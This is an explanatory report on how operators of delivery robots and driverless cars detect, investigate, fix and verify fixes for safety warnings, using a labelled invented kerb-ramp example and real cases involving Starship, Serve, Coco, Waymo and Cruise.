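One named person, with a deputy, should be responsible for the warning from start to finish. NHTSA's monitoring of air bag failures lapsed when the employee responsible for it left. The person responsible also needs enough authority to get the map changed. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, sets time targets for risks that remain above "very low" after its first countermeasures, and that its managers track overdue cases.

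*Containment* is a quick, temporary limit that the operator applies before it knows the cause. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists options for self-driving vehicles, from lowering their speed to closing off an area to grounding the fleet. A lower speed would not help here because the robots cause the trouble while standing still. Suppose the new map also marks a trench that a water company has just dug. Restoring the old map would stop the trouble but remove the trench from the map, so the operator keeps the new map and closes the nine crossings to robots.

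If 200 deliveries a day each need a 300-metre detour, the closure adds 60 km of driving a day, or 3%, and sends more robots over neighbouring crossings, which staff should also watch. The closure should expire after two weeks unless the owner renews it, because a temporary fix that works tends to become permanent without anyone fixing the cause.

*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026), an article by Serve Robotics' head of safety, describes a similar process. The company says it identifies hazards and decides how much risk it will accept before it sends robots into a city. When a robot finds that it cannot safely continue, a supervisor guides it without escalating the matter. When a robot detects an impact, a supervisor reviews the event and may pass it to an incident response team, which decides whether someone has to fetch the robot. Staff from several departments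 then look for the root cause, make any necessary changes and reassess the risk before the robot goes back to work. Serve says it also studies other companies' incidents.

This is the company's own account, and it gives no deadlines, no approver for changes and no conditions for stopping the whole fleet. It also defines harm mainly as energy that reaches a human body through a collision, heat or an electric shock. A robot on a ramp touches nobody, so a supervisor might move it without anyone looking for a cause shared with other incidents. Serve does review issues that people raise, so a complaint might still lead to an investigation.

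### Saving the evidence

Staff should save the logs before they discuss the cause. If the robots in the invented example overwrite their video after seven days, only about three of the twelve recordings will still exist when the monthly count triggers the alarm. The software should therefore save the recording automatically after every override, and staff should save it after every complaint.

Besides the override log, the engineers need the sensor data, a record of what the supervisor could see, and ordinary stops for comparison. One engineer writes a rule that finds any stop of more than 20 seconds on a kerb ramp, and runs it over the remaining position data, which the robots keep for much longer than video. It finds 240 such stops at the nine crossings in 30 days, of which 12 (5%) are known to have blocked anyone. A team that studied only those 12 might have blamed the evening rush hour,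 when most people were about, although the robots stopped on the ramps all day.

Companies with far larger budgets struggle with this step. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that work on self-driving vehicles. A product engineer described trouble getting complete logs from vehicles in other regions. A system tester described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and nobody could reproduce under the same conditions. The interviewees had no general solution to that problem, which is a good reason to save as much data as possible the first time a failure occurs.

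### Looking past "supervisor error"

The robot blocked the ramp for 90 seconds, and the supervisor moved it only after the woman phoned. From the override log, a manager could easily conclude "supervisor failed to notice obstruction", order a refresher course and close the case.

The invented operator's team asks further questions:

| Question | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the supervisor react so late? | The supervisor had eight robots and another request open, and the system gives no alert when a robot waits at a crossing | Override log |
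| Would a colleague have been quicker? | Seven other supervisors took between 40 and 130 seconds in the other 11 events | Override log |
| Why was the robot on the ramp? | The waiting point was a metre too far forward | Map |
| Why did an employee put it there? | Trees hid the ramps in the aerial photographs, and the instructions said "as close to the kerb as possible" | Watching the employee edit a map |
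| Why did nobody catch the mistake? | Software updates had to pass tests, but map updates did not | Release records |
| Why did the operator move the points? | Managers wanted quicker crossings because the company penalises late deliveries | Interviews |

A different supervisor would have changed little. The design of the alert, the workload, the map instructions, the missing test and the delivery penalty all contributed, and the operator can change each of them. Training also contributed if instructors taught supervisors that a robot close to the kerb is in the right place.

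Interviews tend to produce plausible explanations, so the team should test each link where it can. Replaying the twelve events with the old map would show whether the robots still stop on the ramps. If they do, the map is not the only cause, and may not be a cause at all.

Hospital investigators rarely get this far. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents in Australian health services. In nearly every report, the investigators said they took a systems approach. Yet the researchers classified 47% of the contributing factors as concerning people, such as a nurse's decision or communication within a team, and 32 investigations identified no other kind of factor. The median report listed two factors, whereas human factors experts found 15 or 16 in aviation studies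 that the researchers cite.

Bowditch and colleagues suggest that investigators rely too much on interviews and documents, where individual actions are easy to find, and seldom watch people work. In the invented case, an investigator who only read the instructions for map editors would probably have missed the aerial photographs.

Some investigators also expect managers to ignore any recommendation that costs money. An operator can reduce that pressure by choosing investigators who do not report to the manager whose decisions they are examining. *RCAs become RCA2s under new NPSF guidelines* (2015) summarises US guidelines that also keep people directly involved in an event off the team that analyses it. The team still needs to hear from the supervisor, who knows what was on the screen that evening.

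### Choosing a remedy

Safety engineers rank remedies by how little they depend on people doing the right thing every time. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which the US public health agency wrote for workplaces, has five levels. For the kerb ramps they might look like this:

| Level | Remedy for the invented fleet |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Plan routes that never use the nine crossings |
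| Substitute something safer | Move the waiting points to a wider place 3 metres back |
| Engineering controls | Make the map editor reject any waiting point on a ramp |
| Administrative controls | Train supervisors to clear ramps, or give each of them fewer robots |
| Protective equipment | No useful equivalent, since an operator cannot equip passers-by |

Training is a weak fix because it has to work at every stop. Even if trained supervisors cleared the ramp in time at 95% of the 240 monthly stops, they would still fail at 12. The other 228 interventions would add work for people who were already too busy to notice the stops. New supervisors will not have taken the course and experienced ones will forget parts of it, whereas a map editor that rejects waiting points on ramps does not rely on anyone's memory.

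Weak remedies are still common. In the Australian investigations, only 6% of the recommendations were strong, while 43% were weak, typically training or a reminder. The researchers judged strength by the type of remedy and did not measure the results. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, describes a patient who received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear conversations between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended discussing the case at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. They did not explain what had been unclear, so their recommendations were unlikely to fix it.

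Training is still useful when staff need to learn a new procedure. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for every analysis, which is a sensible minimum for robots too.

The hypothetical operator moves the waiting points back, changes the map editor and rewrites the instructions. It also stops counting time at crossings towards late deliveries. The change to the map editor matters most in the long run because it protects every crossing mapped from then on. An operator that bought its robots may need to involve the manufacturer in some changes, because modifying a robot can create legal duties and the two are expected to share safety information under ISO 31101, the robot-service standard.

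### When the fix creates a new hazard

CDC advises comparing a substitute's risks with those of what it replaces. If the robot waits 3 metres back, a parked van may hide traffic from its cameras, so the robot may wait longer or enter the road late. The robot may also block the sidewalk instead of the ramp. A 60 cm wide robot on a 1.5 metre sidewalk leaves only 90 cm, which is tight for some wheelchairs. If two of the nine crossings have sidewalks that narrow, the operator keeps those two closed and moves the waiting points at the other seven.

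More cautious driving software has the same drawback, because a robot that stops whenever it is unsure will block people more often, even though it hits fewer of them. Waymo therefore treats "impeded progress" as a separate safety criterion. Before a release, the company compares the expected rate of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars with a target, and estimates how many collisions these events might contribute to.

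Tests on a four-legged inspection robot show how an overall improvement can conceal this. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) compared two experimental navigation programs for a robot made by the Swiss company ANYbotics. In 429 simulated tests, the older program reached its goal 40% of the time and the newer one 71%. An automatic safety stop ended 42% of the older program's runs and 8% of the newer one's.

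In one layout, with two offset boxes, the newer program never triggered the safety stop. But it failed in some other way in 31% of runs, compared with 13% for the older program. Most of those failures were presumably timeouts, the study's other category of failure, and a robot that times out on a sidewalk is probably blocking someone's way.

### Updating the hazard log and the safety argument

The operator should now correct its hazard log, operating limits and safety case. The *hazard log* is a running list of known hazards, their causes and the measures against them. The operating limits set where and when the robots may work. The *safety case* is the written argument that the service is safe. The standard UL 4600 defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence".

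| Document | Before the signal | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Robot obstructs sidewalk. Measure: supervisor moves it | New entry: waiting robot strands someone in the road. Cause: map. Measures: new waiting points, map editor check |
| Operating limits | Any crossing with a signal | Only crossings where a waiting robot leaves the ramp free and at least 1.2 m of sidewalk clear |
| Safety case | "Supervisors clear obstructions promptly" | "Waiting robots leave kerb ramps free" |
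| Measure in the field | None | No more than 4 ramp stops of over 20 seconds per 10,000 km |

Some engineers also give each hazard a score. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger) describes a disinfection robot whose developers recorded a risk priority number before and after a fix. The number usually comes from scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. The ramp hazard might fall from 9 × 6 × 7 = 378 to 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, with severity staying at 9 because a car would do just as much damage. A scratched lid that scores 2 × 9 × 3 also comes to 54, so the product alone is not enough to rank hazards.

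The last row of the table follows UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. It requires *safety performance indicators*, which connect field data to the safety case. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains that an indicator needs a measurement, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. The number of ramp stops becomes an indicator only when the operator has decided how many would prove the claim "waiting robots leave kerb ramps free" wrong. If the count passes that threshold, the operator has to correct the service, the argument in the safety case, or both.

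One bad event does not always disprove a claim. If the safety case allows one event of some kind per 100 million km, the first event could be the one allowed, and staff have to check the whole fleet's history to find out. It is more dangerous to assume that a claim is true because its indicator looks fine. Ratiu and colleagues point out that the claim can still be false, because no indicator catches every violation.

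UL 4600 requires a company to use *leading* indicators, such as ramp stops, which warn of harm beforehand, as well as *lagging* indicators, which count harm after it has happened. Ratiu and colleagues propose an extra alarm for any harm that occurs without a warning from a leading indicator. The blocked ramps would have triggered this alarm because the invented operator was not measuring anything about ramps.

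*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) extends the idea by tying indicators to assumptions and protective barriers as well as claims. For example, the operator had assumed that a supervisor would soon notice a blocked ramp, and it could have tested that assumption by measuring how long that took. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the idea by using field data to raise or lower confidence in a claim by degrees.

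UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition of UL 4600, uses road vehicles as its worked example. Many of its prompts apply to other ground vehicles, but they are not tailored to sidewalks, so an operator working through them will have to add kerb ramps to the list.

### Turning the event into a permanent test

A *regression test* checks that an old fault has not come back. Engineers can make one from the blocked ramp like this:

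1. They rebuild the crossing in simulation from the saved logs, with the ramp, the sidewalk and a wheelchair user coming across the road.
2. They decide what counts as a pass. The robot must keep off the ramp, leave 1.2 metres clear, and cross within three minutes. Without the time limit, a robot that never moved would pass.
3. They run the test with the map of 3 May. It has to fail, or it does not reproduce the fault.
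4. They run it with the corrected map, adding variations such as a parked van or a second robot.
5. They add it to the tests that every later version of the software and the map must pass.

One run is not enough if the fault appears only sometimes. If a fault shows up in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and engineers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

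ANYbotics' engineers used this approach when field tests of their released software revealed two new kinds of failure, and had simulated tests built around each. All eight engineers surveyed rated the test system effective at finding unknown failures, but three said that turning a real problem into a simulation took a lot of effort. The simulated obstacles also stood still, so a test with a moving wheelchair would need more work.

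Old tests are poor at finding new faults. In the layout with the offset boxes, the newer program had no safety stops in tests that the researchers had generated to make the older program fail. When they searched for situations that were hard for the newer program, it had safety stops in 8% of runs. An operator should therefore keep its old tests and keep looking for new ones. The disinfection robot's developers found new tests by trying to make it fail in real buildings, then added the useful cases to their longer, repeatable tests.

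Simulation also can't replace tests on the real robot. One engineer told Song and colleagues that AI models can behave differently after developers compress them to fit a vehicle's computer. For the ramps, the operator could mark out a crossing in a closed yard and pay wheelchair users to try it with real robots.

### Approving and releasing the change

The person who made a change should not be the only one to approve it. At Waymo, specialists report on each safety criterion, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board also decides how widely and how quickly the release may roll out, and how many miles the fleet may drive with it in each city. At a small operator, it is enough for a mapping manager to propose the change, an engineer from another team to check it, and the head of safety to approve it.

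They need an exact record of what they are approving. For each version, the operator should keep:

- the software, AI models, map and settings, including the waiting distance
- the sensors and other hardware it runs on
- the version of the supervisors' screen and instructions
- the tests it passed and any known faults
- who approved it, and when each robot received it

With that record, anyone can find out what robot 47 was running at 17:42. UL 4600 likewise requires companies to link indicator data to the configuration that produced them. Doing this by hand is unreliable. When Ortega and colleagues reviewed ten months of tests on the disinfection robot, they had to set aside 238 log files because nothing connected them to a test report.

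In a *staged release*, a few robots get the change first, and the operator widens the release only if the results are good. One company in Song and colleagues' study sets a mileage target for each stage, though an expert at another said it was hard to know how much driving is enough. The distance needed depends on how common the event was before the change. By the rule of three, driving a distance of about 3 ÷ the old rate without an event is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen.

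The old map caused 40 ramp stops per 10,000 km, so 750 km without one is enough. The robot blocked somebody only twice per 10,000 km, so the same check for those events takes 15,000 km without one.

| Robots with the new map (invented fleet) | Kilometres a day | Days to drive 750 km | Days to drive 15,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3.75 | 75 |
| 30 | 600 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 7.5 |

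The operator can therefore tell within four days whether the first ten robots still stop on ramps, but would need two and a half months to tell whether they block fewer people. Both estimates assume that these robots use the reopened crossings as often as the fleet did before. The operator could send them there more often, but should then count crossings instead of kilometres.

Before the release begins, the operator should write down what would end it, such as contact with a person, a robot in the road against the signal, or a rise in blocked sidewalks. If one of these occurs, staff carry out a *rollback*, returning the robots to the earlier version. Here that version is the faulty map, so they must close the seven reopened crossings again at the same time. An unrehearsed rollback could easily bring the blocked ramps back.

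Any supervisor should be able to stop a robot, and the manager on duty should be able to close a route or halt a release. The head of safety needs the power to ground the fleet without asking the people responsible for sales. Waymo says that single events have blocked an entire deployment or restricted one already under way. It makes sense to let one person stop the robots but require two to restart them, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a needless injury. A fleet-wide stop can be an exception, because 100 robots that all stop where they are will block many sidewalks and perhaps some roads. The stop command should make them finish crossing and pull over somewhere safe.

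### Did the fix work?

The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, written for US hospitals, distinguish process measures, which confirm that staff carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. For example, after a map correction, checking that all 100 robots have the corrected map is a process measure, and checking whether people can get onto the sidewalk is an outcome measure.

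At 2 events per 10,000 km, the whole fleet needs 15,000 km without a blocked ramp, or seven and a half days. A fix that prevented half the events would pass this test only 22% of the time, and one that prevented 90% would pass about three-quarters of the time. The old rate is also uncertain because it comes from just 12 events. If the true rate was 1 per 10,000 km, which is plausible, the fleet needs 30,000 km.

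Comparing counts before and after a fix can give evidence of improvement even if some events still occur. Suppose the fleet has 12 events at the reopened crossings in the 60,000 km before the fix and four in the 60,000 km after it. If the event rate had not changed, the chance of four or fewer of the 16 events falling in the second period would be about 4%. The fix has probably helped, but four people still could not get past, and someone should find out why.

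Counts also tend to fall after a bad month whether or not anyone does anything. A crossing that normally has three events a month may attract attention only after a month with eight. The count will probably return to about three the next month, so repainting the kerb will seem to have worked even if it had no effect. Staff can guard against this mistake by comparing the repaired crossings with similar ones that they left alone.

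Serious injuries are too rare for any such check. If the operator expected one per million km, it would need 3 million km without one to support a claim of improvement. The invented fleet would take 1,500 days, or more than four years, to cover that distance, and the robots would have had many other updates by then. The operator therefore has to measure minor events that can lead to the same injuries. Staff should also check that the link between those events and injuries has not changed. If the robots stop on ramps half as often but stay there three times as long, the count will improve while people spend more time stranded in the road.

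A fall in complaints can mean that people have given up on a route. Suppose 400 people with wheelchairs or pushchairs used the nine ramps in the month after the map update, and robots blocked 12 of them, or 3%. Over the following months the operator fixes some of the waiting points, and the number of people blocked drops to six a month. If only 200 people with wheelchairs or pushchairs now use the ramps, the rate is still 3%, and the number fell only because the others go another way. The operator needs to count ramp users in a sample of video, ideally including some from before the update, and ask local disability groups whether their members avoid the crossings.

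### Telling the people who reported

The woman in the wheelchair can help with that check. When a member of staff phones to tell her what the operator found and changed, they can also ask whether she still uses the crossing and whether robots get in her way there. The guidelines in *RCAs become RCA2s under new NPSF guidelines* include reporting back to whoever first reported an event. The supervisors who made the overrides and the employee who edited the map should also hear the result.

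ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an American association of healthcare risk managers, recommends meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting to review the results and deal with unfinished actions, then checking for 12 to 18 months that people have kept to the changes. A robot operator may release dozens of maps and software updates in that time. The regression test will cover the ramp in each release, but somebody must also check that the map editor still has no button for overruling the warning and that managers have not started counting time at crossings again.

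## What happened in deployments that received warnings?

The blocked kerb ramp in the invented fleet closely resembles a real case from 2019, when a delivery robot in Pittsburgh left a wheelchair user in the road. For that case and four others, there is enough public evidence to trace what people reported, what the operator knew, what it changed and whether the problem recurred. Two of the five involve self-driving cars, because regulators publish far more about cars than about sidewalk robots. Most explanations of causes and fixes come from the companies, and outsiders have confirmed few of them.

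### Pittsburgh, 2019: a robot on the kerb ramp

On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, crossed a busy four-lane street and found a robot standing on the kerb ramp at the far side. Starship Technologies was then testing about 25 delivery robots around the campus. Ackerman recalls in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) that the robot stood perhaps three inches (8 cm) from the edge and the walk signal was about to end. She bumped her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which was painful and could have left her stuck halfway. She wrote in CityLab (2019) that the traffic light turned green while she was still in the street.

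She described the event on Twitter that afternoon. The university paused the tests less than two hours later, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

Starship had reason to expect the problem. Martines (2019), in *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland, Pa., Sidewalks*, reports that the city made the company meet local disability advocates before it issued a permit, because officials were worried about wheelchair users. Another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a robot had blocked her on a sidewalk earlier the same month, according to The Spoon's *Starships robots pulled from University of Pittsburgh after accessibility incident*. She also told Martines about a robot that sat on a kerb ramp for three traffic-light cycles, which may be the same event. It is unclear whether she had told Starship.

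The robots had begun to travel without human handlers only days before Ackerman met one. A handler would probably have moved the robot off the ramp, so the earlier tests could not show how often an unaccompanied robot would block a ramp.

Starship's account changed within a day. On Tuesday morning its spokesman, Henry Harris-Burland, apologised and said the robots were meant to wait behind the ramp, but the map had an error at this intersection. Late that evening, after staff had watched the robot's video, the company issued a new statement without the apology. It said it was glad to see that Ackerman had travelled past the robot "without stopping", Moss reports in *Food robot testing has resumed*.

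Ackerman and the company disagree less than this suggests. She had always said that she got past the robot, and the company had already conceded that the robot was in the wrong place. In the second statement, the company judged the event by its outcome, although a car could have hit her wheelchair. The statement also led to a wave of abuse, with strangers telling her to come back "when you're in the hospital", and she no longer felt safe on her campus.

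Starship changed the map to leave more room at the intersection and said it would review the other intersections on campus. Tests resumed on Friday, four days after the event, with human supervision restored. Restoring supervision was a sensible safeguard while the company checked the remaining crossings, though it did not say how many had the same error.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether the problem returned. The university declared the service operational in January 2020, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, but the pandemic soon interrupted it. Starship published no count of robots waiting on ramps, and Harris-Burland did not answer when Martines asked how many access complaints the company had received.

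A better map could fix only part of the problem, because waiting for people to go around the robot is a poor default when some of them can't. On the same Monday, a robot in the middle of a sidewalk blocked Heather Tomko, who also uses a wheelchair. Ackerman doubted that a robot could wait anywhere near a crossing without getting in somebody's way. The following summer, Girma (2020), a deafblind lawyer who walks with a guide dog, described standing in front of a delivery robot that did not move.

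### Los Angeles, 2025: a robot that tried to give way

Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood on 12 September 2025 when a Serve robot kept moving into his path. It then cut across the sidewalk and stopped, and his scooter ran into it. His video of the encounter drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025).

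Chaney also says that the robot backed into him after the collision, in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025). Serve says the robot did not reverse, according to a machine-written summary, Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter Prompts Serve*. An operator has good reason to release a record of the wheels' rotation in such a dispute, because it would quickly show whether the robot reversed.

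Serve said that its software for predicting pedestrians' movements and giving way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way". The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. If that is right, other robots with the same software probably had the same fault.

Stopping is usually safe when a robot is driving towards somebody, but here it added to the danger because Chaney was accelerating to get round the robot. If a scooter travels at 2 m/s and its rider needs a second to react, it covers 2 metres before the rider begins to brake, so the rider cannot avoid hitting a robot that stops 1 metre ahead.

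What Serve knew before the collision is not public. Another of its robots blocked a fire engine in Hollywood within days of the collision, but that incident may have had a different cause. Afterwards, the company promised to improve the robots' navigation but did not say what it would change or what test the changes would have to pass.

Chaney had asked Serve to set up an accessibility council, and Particle.news reports that the company pledged one. In the summer of 2026, Serve's accessibility manager, Michele Lee, described in *The Americans With Disabilities Act (ADA) Is For Everyone* her work on new sounds and lights for the robots, her use of their data to map broken kerb ramps, and the company's sponsorship of disability events. She did not mention a council, though one may exist. Sounds can help a blind pedestrian locate a robot, but they don't prevent a robot from wrongly predicting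 a scooter's path.

Later injury reports do not show whether this fault came back. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone, and residents who complained of blocked sidewalks. It covers both Serve and Coco and does not link any event to the prediction software. Serve could find out by comparing its logs from before and after the update, counting in how many of every 1,000 encounters with a mobility scooter the robot changed direction more than once.

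Chaney and Ackerman both got a quick answer by going public, but strangers treated them badly for it. Chaney received death threats, and some commenters accused him of staging the collision for money. Other people who saw this may decide to say nothing.

### Chicago, 2026: two broken bus shelters

On 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town. Two days later a Coco robot broke the glass of another, about two miles away. The city confirmed that both robots had struck the glass and that the companies would pay for repairs. All other information about the causes comes from the companies.

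None of the earlier Chicago incidents that GovTech describes involved glass, so the main warning Coco had was Serve's crash. Video of that crash spread quickly, and Coco's managers could have told supervisors the same day to keep robots out of bus shelters, an instruction they gave after Coco's own crash. Nobody has said publicly whether they considered doing so.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had simultaneously failed to detect the glass. Coco's Carl Hansen blamed dull light, which made the glass hard to detect, and a supervisor who chose to go through the shelter to avoid one of its posts. Coco had announced a new visual positioning system less than two weeks earlier, but told Popular Science that the crash was unrelated to geolocation.

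| | Serve | Coco |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cause | Three sensors missed the glass | Dull light and a supervisor's decision |
| First change | Robots slow down near bus shelters | Supervisors must never drive through a shelter |
| Further change | Better glass detection, in software and in the next hardware | More training and clearer guidance |
| Works only if | The robot knows that it is near a shelter | Every supervisor remembers the rule |
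| Danger that remains | Glass in other places, until detection improves | Robots that still miss glass in dull light |

Serve's remedy is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's memory. A slower robot hits with less force and gives a supervisor more time to step in, but it will still hit glass it cannot detect. The speed limit reduces the harm, but fixing the problem requires better detection. Serve said in April that it had improved how its system interprets glass, according to a news report reposted on longform.social.

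Slowing down also leaves open why the Serve robot turned into the shelter. Popular Science reports that video shows the robot almost halfway past the shelter before it suddenly veers into it. Failing to detect the glass explains only why the robot did not stop.

Coco's remedy addresses only half of its explanation for the crash. Hansen told the GRASP Lab's source that the crash "was not a sensor malfunction", but he also said that the sensors had trouble detecting the glass. A supervisor who relies on a camera in the same dull light may have the same trouble. Software could enforce the new rule on every trip by rejecting any route through a shelter, and Coco would need only the shelters' positions to build it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are working on an ultrasonic sensor that might help both companies, because even transparent glass reflects sound.

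The accounts also disagree about when the first crash happened. The owner of the security camera said Sunday morning, the GRASP Lab's source says about 4 p.m., and Popular Science dates it to Monday. The time matters because light is a suspected cause, so anyone who wants to reproduce the failure needs to know where the sun was.

### The first in a million miles

Coco said that this was its first collision with "a structure like this" in more than a million miles. One collision over that distance is consistent with a true rate between about 0.03 and 5.6 per million miles.

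The denominator is a bigger problem, because many of those miles were in other cities or on streets without shelters. Coco and Serve robots traveled a total of nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025. Suppose that total had reached 60,000 by the time of the crashes. At one shelter crash per million miles, the chance of two or more crashes in that distance would be less than 1 in 500. This test is rough because the crashes themselves prompted it, but it suggests the true rate on Chicago's streets was well above one per million. Crashes per 1,000 shelters passed would be a much better measure.

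No repeat of either crash seems to have become public by early December 2026. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports the company's expansion at that time. How reassuring the lack of reported crashes is depends on how often such crashes happened before. If the robots had since driven 200,000 miles in the city, a rate of one crash per million miles would give an 82% chance of no crash even without a fix. At one per 30,000 miles, about six or seven crashes would be expected without a fix, so their absence would be strong evidence that something had worked.

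The season also matters. Vijay Kumar, the university's dean of engineering, points out that dirt and snow make glass easier to detect, while rain can wash it clean. Both crashes happened in cloudy weather at about 2°C, and such weather was only beginning to return in December.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driverless taxi going around a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo said the lights weren't visible from the car's position and that it had already improved the software.

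The best evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record passing cars. On 20 November the district wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 violations by its cars since the school year began in August. Five were in November, after Waymo had told the district about a software update. In one case, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were loading and unloading, but Waymo declined. Schools in Atlanta reported six violations, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026).

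| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Video from Atlanta |
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes updating all affected cars, by its own account |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall |
| January 2026 | More violations in Austin |
| March 2026 | Last school bus citation, according to Waymo |
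| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

The recall covered 3,067 cars (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026). Waymo had finished the update three weeks earlier, so the recall was in one sense a formality. The fault could make a car pass a bus after slowing down or stopping (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). In such cases the software had presumably detected something and then wrongly let the car proceed. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*).

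The violations continued after the update. In December the Austin district let Waymo record its buses with their lights and stop arms in use, but more violations followed in January. A preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board describes one in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Improving the car's software would not have prevented this, because the assistant made the mistake.

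A police officer at the Austin school district pointed out that 98% of drivers who receive one school bus citation never receive another, and argued that Waymo's software was not learning the same way. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its fleet meets many more stopped buses than a single driver does. But Waymo can change every car at once, so the officer was right to expect more of it.

### Did Waymo's fix work?

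According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA now says that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency has not published the total. In its query, which covers 2,895 cars, it will examine the fix and the causes of the later incidents, but it has not reached a finding.

Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it lowered the weekly rate, because the count may cover more school weeks after the fix than before it. If NHTSA's count runs from August 2025 to early November 2026, it covers about 13 school weeks before the fix and 35 after it. If the fix had done nothing, about 73% of the incidents would have fallen in the later period, and more if the fleet grew. If the true share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by about 44%. That would be an improvement, but a recall is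 supposed to remove the defect completely.

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, which points to a later and larger improvement. Austin alone recorded about 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025. At that rate, it would have recorded about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If the district still checks its footage and issues citations as it did before, the absence of citations suggests that the rate has fallen by at least 90%.

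Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. In that case, the recall fix was inadequate, and something Waymo changed afterwards worked much better. But citations can miss incidents, because a bus without a working camera doesn't record violations, and officials may have seen violations for which nobody issued a ticket. NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met each month, which Waymo can probably extract from its logs.

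### San Francisco, 2023: fire engines and a pedestrian

San Francisco's fire department began reporting trouble with driverless cars well before one operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, injured a pedestrian there in October 2023. In April 2022 a Cruise car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. That June another drove over a hose that firefighters were using. In January 2023 a Cruise car approached the hoses at a fire and stopped only after firefighters broke its front window.

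By August 2023 the department had recorded 55 cases of interference that year involving Cruise and its competitor Waymo. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, took them to the state regulator. Cruise replied that its cars had met emergency vehicles in the city more than 168,000 times in seven months. Even if all 55 cases had been Cruise's, that would be about one in 3,000 encounters. That rate puts the reports in proportion, but blocking even one fire engine on its way to a burning house could cause serious harm.

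On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Genevieve Shiroma, the commissioner who voted against, wanted more information about the problems with emergency services first. A week later a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits, asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed.

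On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

A law firm later hired by Cruise found that staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the second movement at their first meeting. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The firm concluded that staff had meant to let the video show what happened without explaining it, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024, the company admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

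Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so they would stay still after a collision of this kind. No one knows whether the change would have worked on San Francisco's streets, because Cruise never resumed driverless rides there and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

### Could the fire department's reports have predicted the injury?

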